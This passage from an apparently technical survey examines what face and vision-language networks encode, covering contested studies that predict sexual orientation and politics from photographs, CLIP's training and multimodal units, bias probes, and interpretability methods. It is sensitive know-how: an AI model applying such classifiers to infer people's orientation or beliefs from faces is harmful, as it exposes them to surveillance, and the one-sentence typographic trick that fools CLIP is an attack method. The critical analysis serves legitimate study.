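Camera angle can explain the differences in jaws and foreheads, which are hard to attribute to grooming. A phone held below the face makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller. If straight men tend to hold the phone low, straight women high, and gay men and lesbians level, the composites will show the pattern that Wang and Kosinski found, even if the groups' faces have exactly the same shape. The nostrils were also more prominent in the composites of straight men and lesbians, which fits this explanation. A real difference in face shape would change the outline of the face in the same way, so the outline can't show which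 explanation is right.

One of Kosinski and Wang's replies is that training on identity made the network concentrate on fixed features. But identity-trained embeddings also reveal glasses, hats and head angle, often more clearly than the shape of the nose. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite the researcher Tom White's tests of VGG-Face itself. A classifier fitted to the network's output distinguished happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time and identified every right-facing head among 576 images.

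Kosinski and Wang also found similar accuracy on Facebook pictures, so the result is not limited to dating sites, but people choose their Facebook pictures too. A better argument is that human judges did no better with these photographs than earlier judges did with standardised ones, which suggests that the pictures contained few obvious cues. A network could still use cues that people overlook, such as a slight difference in camera height.

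The two sides agree more about privacy. Kosinski and Wang point out that people make many grooming choices unconsciously, so a prediction based entirely on grooming would still expose them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues share the privacy concern, but attribute it to mass surveillance rather than to any special power of AI to read faces.

### A replication with 25 coloured squares

In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) repeated the experiment with 20,910 dating photographs from many countries. He used a version of the same network, a classifier based on distances between points on the face, and a new classifier given almost no facial detail. For the new one, he shrank each cropped face to five pixels by five and fitted a logistic regression to the 75 colour values.

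| Information given to the classifier | Men (AUC) | Women (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, one photograph | 68% | 77% |
| Embedding, three photographs | 78% | 88% |
| Distances between facial points, one photograph | 62% | 72% |
| 25 coloured squares, one photograph | 63% | 72% |

The 25 squares predicted the label as well as the facial measurements did, although they are too coarse to measure a nose from. Straight women and gay men had brighter faces on average, which could reflect make-up, lighting, the type of phone or skin tone. The squares also preserve some layout, such as a dark area where a beard would be. That layout may matter, because a single average colour predicted the label barely better than chance from one photograph.

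The blur test shows that better-than-chance prediction does not require detailed face shape. The full embedding did about five points better, but the test does not show what accounts for the difference.

Leuner's other tests count against some simple versions of the critics' explanation. The AUC for men was still 67% when both groups had equal numbers of bearded and clean-shaven men, and also when he balanced glasses. Head angles correlated only weakly with the label (0.16 at most). But he had already discarded photographs with large head angles, which limits any correlation, and he balanced one cue at a time, whereas the critics had proposed many cues acting together.

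He also tested three pairs of pictures of the critics, who had made themselves look stereotypically straight in one picture and stereotypically gay in the other. Each classifier gave both pictures in a pair the same label. That suggests the label did not depend on a beard or glasses alone, but there were only six pictures, and those in each pair had similar lighting and backgrounds.

The source of the photographs is a more serious problem. All the photographs of straight people came from one website. Over 90% of the photographs of gay people that Leuner retrieved came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for lesbians. A classifier could therefore succeed partly by telling websites apart. Leuner mentions that sites may compress pictures differently. They may also attract people from different countries, in which case skin tone would help to identify the site.

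He also split the photographs at random into fitting and test sets, and does not describe keeping all of one person's pictures in the same set. A probe on an identity-trained embedding can do well on a new picture of someone whose other pictures were used to fit it, so some of his scores may be too high.

The two studies also differ on which parts of the face are informative. Wang and Kosinski found that the outline was among the best predictors, but Leuner found that it was among the worst and that the eyes were the most useful. Leuner's classifiers also did better for women, while Wang and Kosinski's did better for men. If hormones had a strong effect on bone, the results should be more consistent, although differences in the samples' age and ethnicity may explain some of the inconsistency.

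Kosinski and Wang count a second study, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), as a successful replication. According to its title, the prediction depends on how people present themselves, so the study supports Kosinski and Wang's warning about privacy more than their explanation based on face shape.

A dispute about the original data also remains unresolved. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman published a claim by an anonymous correspondent, who had shuffled the records that Wang and Kosinski shared, selected photographs again, and found that every AUC fell below 57%. Gelman had not checked the analysis. A programming error that separated the embeddings from their labels would also push the AUC towards 50%, so the claim is weak evidence until someone checks it independently.

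### Liberals and conservatives

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) applied the same approach to politics on a much larger scale. He used one photograph of each of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, taken from a dating website and Facebook. Another pretrained face network, VGGFace2, turned each tightly cropped photograph into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression used these numbers to separate self-described liberals from conservatives.

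The AUC was between 70% and 73% in the four samples. People reach about 55% on similar tasks, and a 100-question personality test gave 66% for the Facebook users. Kosinski left out about half of the dating site's users because they had chosen another answer, such as centrist or "don't know". The figures therefore measure how well the classifier separates self-described liberals from conservatives, not how well it would classify a user picked at random.

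Age, sex and ethnicity explain part of the result, since in the United States older people, men and white people are more likely to be conservative. When Kosinski compared only pairs of people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, the AUC fell by about 3.5 points, to between 65% and 71%.

This study avoids the main weakness in Leuner's data because its liberals and conservatives came from the same websites. A classifier fitted to American dating profiles also reached 71% on Facebook and 67% on British dating profiles, so it relied on cues that hold across sites and countries. Those cues could still come from how people present themselves, since liberals in different countries may share tastes in grooming or ways of posing.

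Kosinski tested several such habits in the Facebook sample. Head angle alone predicted political orientation with 58% accuracy, and emotional expression with 57%. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and were more likely to look surprised. Facial hair and glasses did barely better than chance. All of these together reached 59%, well short of the 73% from the embedding.

The remaining 14 points cannot safely be attributed to face shape, because another program had estimated the head angles and expressions, with errors, and the list left out make-up, tanning, weight and lighting. Kosinski himself accepts that better measurements of changeable features might account for the whole result. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* notes that researchers had not yet used heat maps to check which parts of the pictures the political predictions depended on.

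In 2024, Kosinski, Wang and Poruz Khambatta ran a study that controlled for many of the confounds critics had raised. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, the predictions correlated with political orientation at 0.22. We can compare this with the earlier study by using the formula that linked a single unit's r² to its accuracy and assuming two equally large groups. The earlier study's AUC of 72% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, and a correlation of 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of about 62%. On this rough conversion, predictions from the controlled photographs account for about 5% of the variation in politics, compared with 15% for the dating profiles. We would expect a drop if presentation had helped the earlier classifier, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

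The remaining 5% is harder for the critics to explain by grooming. They point instead to the 2024 study's heat maps, which highlighted the slant of the eyebrows, the nostrils, the outer lip and the edge of the jaw. Tilting the head forward changes these parts of a photograph most. Real differences in the jaw or nose would highlight some of the same places, so tilt is a plausible but unproven cause. A more direct test would measure each sitter's head tilt and compare only liberals and conservatives with the same tilt.

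### Telling the explanations apart

The competing explanations predict different results when researchers control one thing at a time.

| Test | If the cue is lasting face shape | If it is grooming or expression | If it is the camera or website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same camera, height, lighting and file processing for everyone | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| The same, without glasses, make-up or beards, and with neutral faces | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
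| Only 3D measurements of the bones of the face | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| One unchanged head, rendered from different camera heights | Score hardly moves | Score hardly moves | Score moves |

Several cues probably contribute at once, so the size of each drop in accuracy would be more informative than whether accuracy drops. The best design would use two sets of photos of the same people, one they posted themselves and one researchers took under fixed conditions. A classifier that was trained on the first set and failed on the second would probably have learned how people present themselves or take photos. Training and testing a classifier on the second set would show how much information remains when conditions are fixed.

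Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an early study using social media in which human judges identified gay men with about 58% accuracy. When the researchers used Facebook pictures that the men's friends had posted, accuracy fell to 52%.

Even a classifier that succeeded with 3D measurements would not confirm the prenatal hormone theory. Genes, childhood nutrition and ancestry also influence face shape, and any of them could differ between two samples of volunteers. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure hormone exposure before birth and show that it predicts both adult face shape and sexual orientation.

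## What changes when a network learns faces together with text?

The networks behind the classifiers for sexual orientation and politics had learned only from photographs and identity labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions. A caption can give a person's name, profession or mood, and can also repeat a prejudice.

### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding u, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding v of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, the task is to find out which caption belongs to which picture. For picture i and caption j, CLIP computes

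Sᵢⱼ = s cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)

where s is a scale that training adjusts along with the weights. Softmax then turns each picture's totals into probabilities over the captions, and each caption's totals into probabilities over the pictures. For N pairs, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ exp Sᵢⱼ ) + ln( exp Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ exp Sⱼᵢ ) ]

This is a contrastive loss, because it falls only when a true pair becomes more similar relative to the wrong pairs. Take a batch of three, with these values of S:

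| Photograph | "Barack Obama giving a speech" | "Hillary Clinton giving a speech" | "A baker with fresh bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Clinton | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Baker | 0 | 0 | 4 |

For the Obama photograph, CLIP assigns the correct caption a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e³ + e⁰) = 0.72, so the loss is 0.33. The loss is the same for the Clinton photograph and 0.04 for the baker's. Matching captions to photographs gives the same losses, so the average loss L is 0.23. If the image encoder recognised only "a politician at a microphone", both speech captions would score 4 with both speech photographs, and L would be 0.48. Training therefore rewards CLIP for telling the two faces apart and connecting each with a name.

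Such details are more useful in a large batch. If 100 of the 32,768 pictures show politicians at microphones, a model that recognises only the scene still has a loss of about ln 100, or 4.6, on each of those pictures. It can reduce that loss further only by using names, parties, countries and other particulars.

Training on captions can lead a network to place pictures of different senators near each other. Captions about senators share words, so the text encoder tends to give them similar embeddings, and the image encoder has to place the senators' pictures near those captions. Identity labels can't teach this grouping, because the identity loss doesn't reward placing two different people near each other. Captions can also link a photograph, a cartoon and a campaign poster of the same person, which may have little in common as pixels but often have the same name in their captions. In the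 2021 paper, CLIP picked the right name out of 100 in 59.2% of cases when tested on photographs of celebrities.

Learning stereotypes can also lower the loss, even if every caption is accurate. Suppose half of all pictures show women, but women appear in 90% of those with "nurse" in the caption. A picture of a woman is then nine times as likely as a picture of a man to have such a caption. If a picture shows only a face, the loss favours a value of S for "nurse" that is ln 9, or 2.2, higher for a woman's face than for a man's. The same paper found that CLIP gave men and women different occupation labels, and attached crime-related labels to some faces. CLIP could choose only from labels that the researchers supplied, so these results also depend on those labels.

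### Units for people, emotions and regions

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for single units with a recognisable meaning in the last convolutional layer of four CLIP image encoders. For each unit, they inspected an image constructed to activate it, along with the dataset pictures and the pictures of printed English words that activated it most. In a sample of 50 units, they could interpret 76%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not yet make sense of the remaining 6%.

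Some of these units respond to one person or character in several forms. A Spider-Man unit responds to photographs of the costume, comic-book drawings and a picture of the word "spider". The image encoder reads the word from the pixels, without the text encoder. Goh and colleagues compared such units to a neuron in a human patient that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. However, CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than one unit each.

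The researchers' most thorough test was of a unit for Donald Trump, the only person with a unit in every CLIP model they examined. They gathered about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand, without seeing the activations. Of the pictures that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. Photographs of his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly, and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags pushed its activation below zero. The unit seems to measure how closely a picture is associated with Trump, with his own face activating it most. The test doesn't show how many pictures of Trump fail to activate the unit strongly.

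One unit responds to the word "Ghana". Its highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are far more common, the pictures mostly had ethnicity in common, so inspecting only the strongest pictures would have given a wrong idea of the unit. By a conservative count, about 4% of units respond to regions of the world, through place names, buildings, clothing and the faces of the most common ethnic group. Other units link a region to a prejudice. An immigration unit responds to Latin America on a map, and a terrorism unit responds to the Middle East and to the word "Islam".

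Dozens of units respond to emotions. A happiness unit responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and a surprise unit responds even when most of the face is hidden. English has many more emotion words than CLIP has emotion units, so Goh and colleagues asked how CLIP matches the rest. They approximated the match between a picture and a text, leaving out the division by the vectors' lengths, as

xᵀWt

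where x holds the activations of the image units, t is the text embedding and W is a matrix of weights. For a fixed text, Wt gives one weight per image unit. "I feel jealous" put its main weights on a unit for success and one for grumpiness, and "I feel bored" on relaxation and grumpiness. As a check, the researchers raised the activation of the top unit while the encoder processed a blank picture, and the score for the emotion word went up. Some combinations were disturbing. "Pressured" gave weight to a unit for Asian culture, and "confident" to one for being overweight.

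Two factors summarising the weights for many emotion words roughly matched pleasure and arousal, the axes of the circle behind EMPATH's photographs. But the weights come from the words, so the pattern may reflect how people write about emotions more than how faces look.

Goh and colleagues also found single units easier to interpret than random directions, though they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement. The units they studied pass through a ReLU, which can set individual units apart from other directions. Training on captions could add to this effect, but units may come to respond to both words and pictures without it. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports units that respond to the content of pictures in a transformer trained only on text. Changing these units' activations could remove a concept from the transformer's captions.

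CLIP is also easy to fool because it reads words in pictures. When "pizza" was printed eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, the model gave the label "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. A name badge or headline could presumably affect its response to a portrait in the same way, so a photograph that contains writing is a poor test of what CLIP has learned about faces.

### Trait words as ready-made probes

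To predict impressions from a network trained to identify faces, researchers had to fit a probe to people's ratings. With CLIP, they can instead use the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person" as the probe's weights. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* to measure which changes to a face alter its match with words for social traits.

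The researchers used 18,000 synthetic faces from an existing dataset, whose makers started from 100 random faces. An image generator turned each face into six versions, one man and one woman of each of three apparent races (Asian, Black and White), and kept everything else as similar as possible. It then made 29 variations of each version by changing only the age, the smile, the lighting or the angle of the head. Nine people rated each image to check that the changes had worked.

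For a face i and an adjective d, Hausladen and colleagues calculated

Δ = cos(i, "a photo of a d person") − cos(i, "a photo of a person")

and averaged it over several phrasings. The subtraction matters because the faces of Asian women matched even the neutral phrase better than the others did, and those of Black men matched it worse. The adjectives came from two psychological theories of how people judge others. They covered warmth, competence, and positive and negative forms of "agency" (roughly, social and economic success) and "communion" (close to warmth), along with progressive and conservative beliefs.

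To compare the attributes, the researchers measured how much Δ changed between pairs of images that differed in only one attribute. Switching to a different random starting face, with sex, race and everything else the same, had the largest effect. Smiling changed Δ more than age did, and lighting changed it about as much as age. This ranking depends partly on the range of each attribute, since attributes such as smiling and age can't be measured on a common scale.

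The direction of the change is more informative than its size. As a frown turned into a smile, the face generally matched positive words better and negative words worse. Changes in lighting and head angle raised or lowered both matches together (correlations of 0.93 and 0.79), so they seem to affect how well a face matches trait words in general without making it look nicer or nastier.

The effects of sex, race and age depended on one another. Frowning Black women had the lowest Δ of any group on seven of the eight dimensions, but Black women with a broad smile had the highest Δ for competence. The match with competence fell with age for White and Black women and stayed roughly constant for men. Smiling lowered the match with negative communion words for men but raised it for Asian and Black women.

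Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis of age on two collections of real photographs, and the distinctive trends for Black women did not appear. They think uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose hid the trends. That is plausible, given how much these attributes affected Δ, but the trends in the synthetic faces could also come from a peculiarity of the image generator. The researchers did find small differences in brightness between the groups.

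The paper describes CLIP's judgements as human-like, mainly because smiling has the expected effect. But some of the age trends differ from those in an earlier study of human raters. The experiment includes no human trait ratings of the same 18,000 faces, which would allow a direct comparison, and it tests only one version of CLIP.

### Mapping face embeddings into CLIP's space

Identity-trained networks learn without captions, but a simple calculation can connect their embeddings to CLIP's text encoder. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, ran the same photographs through a face recognition network and a CLIP-type network. This gave a face embedding a and a CLIP embedding c for each photograph. They then found the matrix W that minimises

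Σ |(a − μₐ)W − (c − μ_c)|²

where μₐ and μ_c are the average embeddings. For a new photograph, (a − μₐ)W + μ_c estimates the embedding that CLIP would have produced. Each column of W is a linear probe, except that its target is one of CLIP's numbers and not a human label. The calculation takes seconds, uses no names or attribute tags and leaves both networks unchanged.

The table gives results for a vision transformer, the face network that did best overall. As a control, Rubab and colleagues replaced W with random numbers.

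| Test | Random matrix | Fitted matrix | CLIP's own embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faces by description, UTKFace | 0.289 | 0.765 | 0.767 |
| Finding faces by description, CelebA | 0.202 | 0.542 | 0.555 |
| Agreement on seven attributes after decoding | 62.6% | 82.7% | 87.3% |
| Choosing the right name out of 500 | 0.1% | 63.0% | 88.7% |

The first two rows give mean average precision, which is 1 if every face that fits a description ranks above every face that doesn't. By this measure, a search for "a person wearing eyeglasses" works almost as well on mapped face embeddings as on CLIP's embeddings.

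For the third row, an image generator turned each mapped embedding back into a picture. CLIP then compared the picture with the original photograph on sex, age band, glasses, beard, expression, hair shade and baldness. Across four face networks and two generators, the picture and the photograph matched on 76–83% of these attributes. The figure was 58–63% for random matrices and for unmapped face embeddings, and 83–87% for CLIP's own embeddings. Unrelated faces often match by chance, for example because neither has a beard, so the improvement over the random score is a better measure than the raw percentage. The fitted mappings closed 70–86% of the gap between the scores for random matrices and for CLIP's own embeddings.

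Using CLIP to evaluate the results is a weakness, because the generators also work from CLIP embeddings, and an error common to both could count as agreement. The searches avoid this problem because the researchers scored them against the datasets' own tags. The generated pictures preserved a general likeness but little identity. A face recognition network gave them a similarity of at most 0.16 to the originals, compared with about 0.5 for two real photographs of one person.

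The names in the last row come from CLIP, since the face network was never given any. The mapping only has to put a celebrity's face close to where CLIP would put it, which is near the written name if the person is famous enough. In another collection, with a different face network, accuracy rose from 11.6% for people with a single photograph to 95.2% for those with more than 50. The type of network also mattered, as a convolutional face network with the same training data and loss reached only 24.7% on the 500 names.

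The results show that a weighted sum of a face embedding's values can recover much of what CLIP's embedding contains about a face. This is a weaker similarity than the matching distances Laakso and Cottrell looked for, because W, like any linear probe, can magnify differences that barely affect the distances between face embeddings.

The results also do not show how much of this common structure comes from training. The random matrix controls for the generator and the search method, but not for the fitting. As with any probe, a stronger control would fit W to the activations of an untrained network or to the pixels. The mapping is also partly specific to the dataset used to fit it. When Rubab and colleagues fitted it on CelebA and searched UTKFace, the score fell from 0.765 to 0.583 for the vision transformer and from 0.734 to 0.365 for the convolutional network ArcFace.

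### Inside models that answer questions

CLIP only scores how well a text fits a picture. Newer vision-language models pass the codes for image patches through a language model, which writes an answer. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) compared the answers of four such models, all from 2025 or earlier, with the models' internal codes. They generated about 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, each showing a worker whose face and sex were not visible.

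When asked to describe a picture, three of the models almost always wrote about "the person". When they had to guess the person's gender, all four mostly answered "male". They did so for 88–97% of the pictures of hairdressers, even though 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artists were the only group that every model labelled mostly female.

To read the internal codes, Marin-Llobet and colleagues projected each patch's activation vector into the model's space of word embeddings and found the 20 nearest words in a list of male and female terms. The patch's score is the average of these terms, with each female term counted as +1 and each male term as −1, so 15 female and five male terms give +0.5. Randomly swapping the terms' labels removed 98% of the signal. For florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers, the codes leaned female in the middle layers, then moved sharply towards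 male at the end. For firefighters and construction workers, they leaned male throughout. Clothing also had a strong effect on the score. Pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female score compared with blue ones.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers filter out female associations but not male ones. The answers alone could also come from a constant preference for "male", which would outweigh a weak female association, as with florists, but not a strong one, as with makeup artists. The evidence for a filter is therefore the layer-by-layer scores, and the researchers did not test how much these depend on the projection method. They have firmer evidence that the middle layers affect the answer. Removing a gender direction there made "female" answers rarer, and adding a female direction changed a "male" answer to "female", while adding a random vector of the same size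 did not.

They also cite *Unveiling the fairness seesaw* (Lan and colleagues, 2025), which found a similar pattern for gender and race bias, with internal codes fairest in the middle layers and less fair towards the end. *Interpretable debiasing of vision-language models for social fairness* (An and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to isolate and suppress features related to social groups.

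Marin-Llobet and colleagues hid the workers' faces, so their results concern what a model infers from clothes and surroundings. The same method could test facial impressions if researchers replaced the male and female terms with words such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" and used faces that differ in one attribute at a time.

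## Does the network use the attributes that can be read out of it?

When Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from a vision-language model, its answers changed, so the model was using that information. For face recognition networks, most of the evidence about sex, age and pose comes from probes, which read an embedding without changing anything. A probe can succeed because it has learned the answers itself, or because training left the attribute in the embedding as a by-product that hardly affects which photographs match.

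### When the probe does the work

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for the first problem. They were probing a language model for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising each word's label. They then subtracted a probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. Probes with a hidden layer did well on both tasks, so their high scores for parts of speech were weak evidence about the language model. Linear probes did almost as well on the real task but much worse on the control task.

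An equivalent control task for faces would label each person by coin toss and give that label to all of the person's photographs. An identity-trained network places one person's photographs close together, so a probe fitted to some of them will usually give the same answer for the rest. If each person were a single point in a space of 512 dimensions, a weighted sum plus a constant could reproduce any labelling of 513 people, for almost any arrangement of the points. It would still have an even chance of reproducing a random labelling of 1,026 people. EMPATH's sex classifier had only 20 people to learn, so it would probably have learned the coin-toss labels as easily as the real ones.

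Testing the probe on new people, as Hill and colleagues did, removes this problem, because no probe can predict randomly assigned labels for new people better than chance. A control task would be more useful for a study like Leuner's, where the same person may appear in both the fitting set and the test set.

The hidden layers of a flexible probe may also do some of the processing that makes an attribute readable, even when the probe is tested on new people. This may have happened in *Beyond Identity*.

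### How much does a readable attribute affect a match?

For the final embedding, we can calculate how much a direction contributes to a match. Take two embeddings u and v, each of length 1, and a direction d, also of length 1. Their cosine similarity splits into two parts:

cos(u, v) = (u · d)(v · d) + the contribution of everything at right angles to d

Suppose every man has a value of +0.1 along d and every woman has a value of −0.1. A linear probe could then identify sex without error, but d would add only 0.01 to the similarity of two people of the same sex and subtract 0.01 from the similarity of a man and a woman. In the larger ArcFace model that Leroy and colleagues tested, the average similarity was 0.71 for two photographs of the same person and close to zero for photographs of different people, so a shift of 0.01 would rarely change whether two photographs were judged to match.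 If the values were +0.5 and −0.5, the shift would be 0.25, and sex would strongly influence which strangers the network confused.

The probe is equally accurate in both cases, but the sizes of the components differ, so researchers can use those sizes to tell which case applies. Reporting them alongside probe scores would take little extra work.

However, the calculation covers only the last step. An earlier layer might use the angle of the head to correct its estimate of nose width, and later layers might then discard the angle. The angle would be hard to read from the embedding even though the network had used it. To find out whether earlier layers use an attribute, researchers have to change something inside the network and then run the remaining layers.

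### Erasing an attribute

One way to change a layer is to erase the direction that a probe found. If d has length 1, the edited activation vector is

h′ = h − (h · d)d

All vectors then have a value of zero along d, so d no longer carries any information. If the network's output stays the same, the network did not need d.

The toy layer with two units, where the probe read the sum of the units, illustrates a limit of this method. Erasing the direction of the sum moves the four faces to these positions:

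| Face | Sex label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | male | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| B | male | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| C | female | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| D | female | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |

All four faces now lie on one line, with the men in the middle and the women at the ends. No weighted sum can separate the men from the women, but a later layer with a ReLU still could, by measuring each face's distance from the centre. A network that behaves normally after such an edit may therefore still be using the attribute.

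In real networks, erasing one direction is seldom enough to stop even linear probes from reading an attribute, because a new probe often finds another direction that works. Amnesic probing, a method from language research, therefore fits and erases repeatedly until new linear probes fail, then measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, research using this method found that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily indicate how important the information was to the model.

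Erasing can also remove too much. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) constructed a sex direction for CLIP's image embeddings and erased it from the embeddings of CelebA photographs. The mix of men and women in search results then came closer to the mix in the whole collection, and a score for the difference, which is 0 when the two match, fell from 0.114 to 0.035. But CLIP got worse at judging hair colour. The lowest AUC among groups such as blond women fell from 0.755 to 0.629.

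That loss has at least two possible explanations. CLIP may have been using sex to predict hair colour, since far more women than men in CelebA have blond hair. Or the erased direction may have carried information about hair as well as sex. Erasure alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A gentler version of the edit kept the AUC at 0.752 but reduced the skew only to 0.079, so it performed better partly because it erased less.

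### Removing units from a network trained on faces and objects

Researchers can also remove units and measure which tasks the network then performs worse. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of test on a single network trained both to identify people and to name objects. The two tasks shared all the hidden layers, and nothing in the training required the network to process them separately.

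They ranked the network's filters separately for each task. A filter's importance is how much the loss on a task rises without it:

importance for faces = face loss without the filter − face loss with it

A filter's importance for object recognition is defined in the same way as its importance for face recognition. The researchers then removed the filters that ranked highest for one task and measured performance on both. In the later layers, removing the filters most important for faces damaged face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those most important for objects did the reverse. In the early layers, the two tasks relied largely on the same filters.

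Removing these filters was bound to do some damage to face recognition, because they were chosen as the ones whose loss hurts it most. The effect on the other task is more informative, because if both tasks had depended on the same filters, the two rankings would have overlapped and removing either set would have damaged both tasks.

Removing a unit and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence of use than selectivity, which only describes when the unit is active. A unit may respond strongly to faces but have a weight of zero to every unit in the next layer, so removing it changes nothing. Another may respond equally to faces and chairs but be the only unit that distinguishes two particular people. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) also reported face units in an untrained AlexNet. These are an extreme case of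 selectivity without use, because that network could not recognise anything.

A unit's selectivity can still be a clue to what the network uses it for. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network trained without labels to tell views of one image from views of other images. The researchers set its face-selective units to zero and measured how well object categories could still be recognised. Recognition tended to fall more for categories that normally activated those units more. The correlation between activation and change in recognition was −0.61, so activation accounted for about 37% of the variation.

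Dobs and colleagues tested whole tasks rather than attributes, so we can't tell from their result whether a face network uses sex or age to identify people. Researchers could use the same method to test this, removing the units that contribute most to reading sex and then measuring how often the network still matches photographs correctly. But sex may be spread over hundreds of units that also carry identity, as Parde and colleagues found. Removing those units would damage recognition whether or not sex was useful, so erasing the directions that encode sex would probably be a fairer test.

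### Training a network to unlearn hats

Researchers can also train a network without an attribute from the start, rather than editing a finished network. In *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on about 252,000 photographs from MAAD-Face. They sorted 19 attributes into five groups: the area around the eyes, the mouth, the nose, hair, and accessories. For each group, they could set the network to predict, ignore or unlearn the attributes.

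For unlearning they used gradient reversal. A small classifier receives the embedding and tries to predict, for example, whether the person is wearing a hat. Its weights w change in the usual way, to lower its error L_a. The weights θ of the face network change so as to lower the identity loss and raise the classifier's error:

Δw = −ε ∂L_a/∂w

Δθ = −ε ( ∂L_id/∂θ − λ ∂L_a/∂θ )

Here λ is the weight given to unlearning relative to recognition, and Dias and colleagues set it to 2. The classifier keeps learning to detect hats, and the face network keeps removing the information the classifier has found.

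They used four benchmarks to measure accuracy in judging whether two photographs show the same person, often at different ages. One benchmark has two versions, so the averages cover five tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identity only | 84.13% |
| Also predict eye, mouth and nose attributes | 84.66% |
| Also predict all five groups | 84.26% |
| Predict eye, mouth and nose attributes, unlearn accessories | 84.74% |
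| Predict eye, mouth and nose attributes, unlearn hair | 84.04% |

Unlearning accessories gave the best average accuracy, and Dias and colleagues conclude that suppressing attributes unrelated to identity can help more than ignoring them. The evidence is weak. The accessories were only hats and earrings, and unlearning them raised the average by 0.08 percentage points, or eight pairs in 10,000. Accuracy rose on three tests and fell on two, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much accuracy varies by chance. Training the network to *predict* hats and earrings, with no other attributes, had also raised the average, from 84.13% to 84.28%. Learning and unlearning the same two attributes both seemed to help, so random variation is a likely explanation.

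It is also uncertain how much the network unlearned. Gradient reversal makes the classifier used in training fail, but a new probe trained on the finished embedding can sometimes still recover the attribute. Dias and colleagues do not report such a probe.

Unlearning hair had a larger effect, reducing average accuracy by 0.62 points, to slightly below that of training on identity alone. Dias and colleagues suspect that hair is a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in a particular collection of photographs but would fail elsewhere. Several photographs of a person may come from the same year and show the same haircut. A network can then match them by the hair and learn less about the face.

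To measure how much the tags alone reveal about identity, they trained classifiers on the tags without the photographs. A classifier given the eight hair tags picked the right person 1.65% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance, so hair in this dataset does carry a lot of information about identity. A classifier given all 19 tags was right 4.65% of the time.

The same classifiers also judged whether two sets of tags belonged to one person. They were right in 79.81% of cases with the hair tags and 75.07% with the tags for hats and earrings, although Dias and colleagues describe the pairs as half same-person and half different. The second figure is surprisingly high. Suppose a tag never changes for a given person and a share p of people have it. Two different people then have different tags with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, so the best possible accuracy from that tag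 is

½ + ½ × 2p(1 − p) ≤ 75%

Earrings alone could produce that score only if half of the people wore them in every photograph and the other half in none. Hats could add a little, but people don't always wear them. Something else about how the pairs were chosen may have raised all of these scores, so the figures for identifying a person are easier to trust.

The drop in accuracy without hair is consistent with a shortcut but doesn't establish one. The hair group includes baldness, sideburns, a receding hairline and grey hair, which are related to sex and age, so unlearning them may also have removed some information about sex and age. A person's hairline also changes fairly slowly. And the loss appeared on benchmarks with different photographs from those in the training set, where a shortcut should have been less useful. Testing the networks on photographs of the same people before and after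 a change of hairstyle would show whether hair is a shortcut or a useful cue.

### Splitting embeddings with sparse autoencoders

Probes and gradient reversal both start with a list of attributes, so neither can find a feature that nobody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders start with the embeddings alone. They rebuild an embedding x by adding up one vector d for each active feature, multiplied by the feature's activation z:

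x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each vector d has as many entries as the embedding and describes what its feature contributes to the embedding. There can be far more vectors than units, so even features in superposition can each have their own vector.

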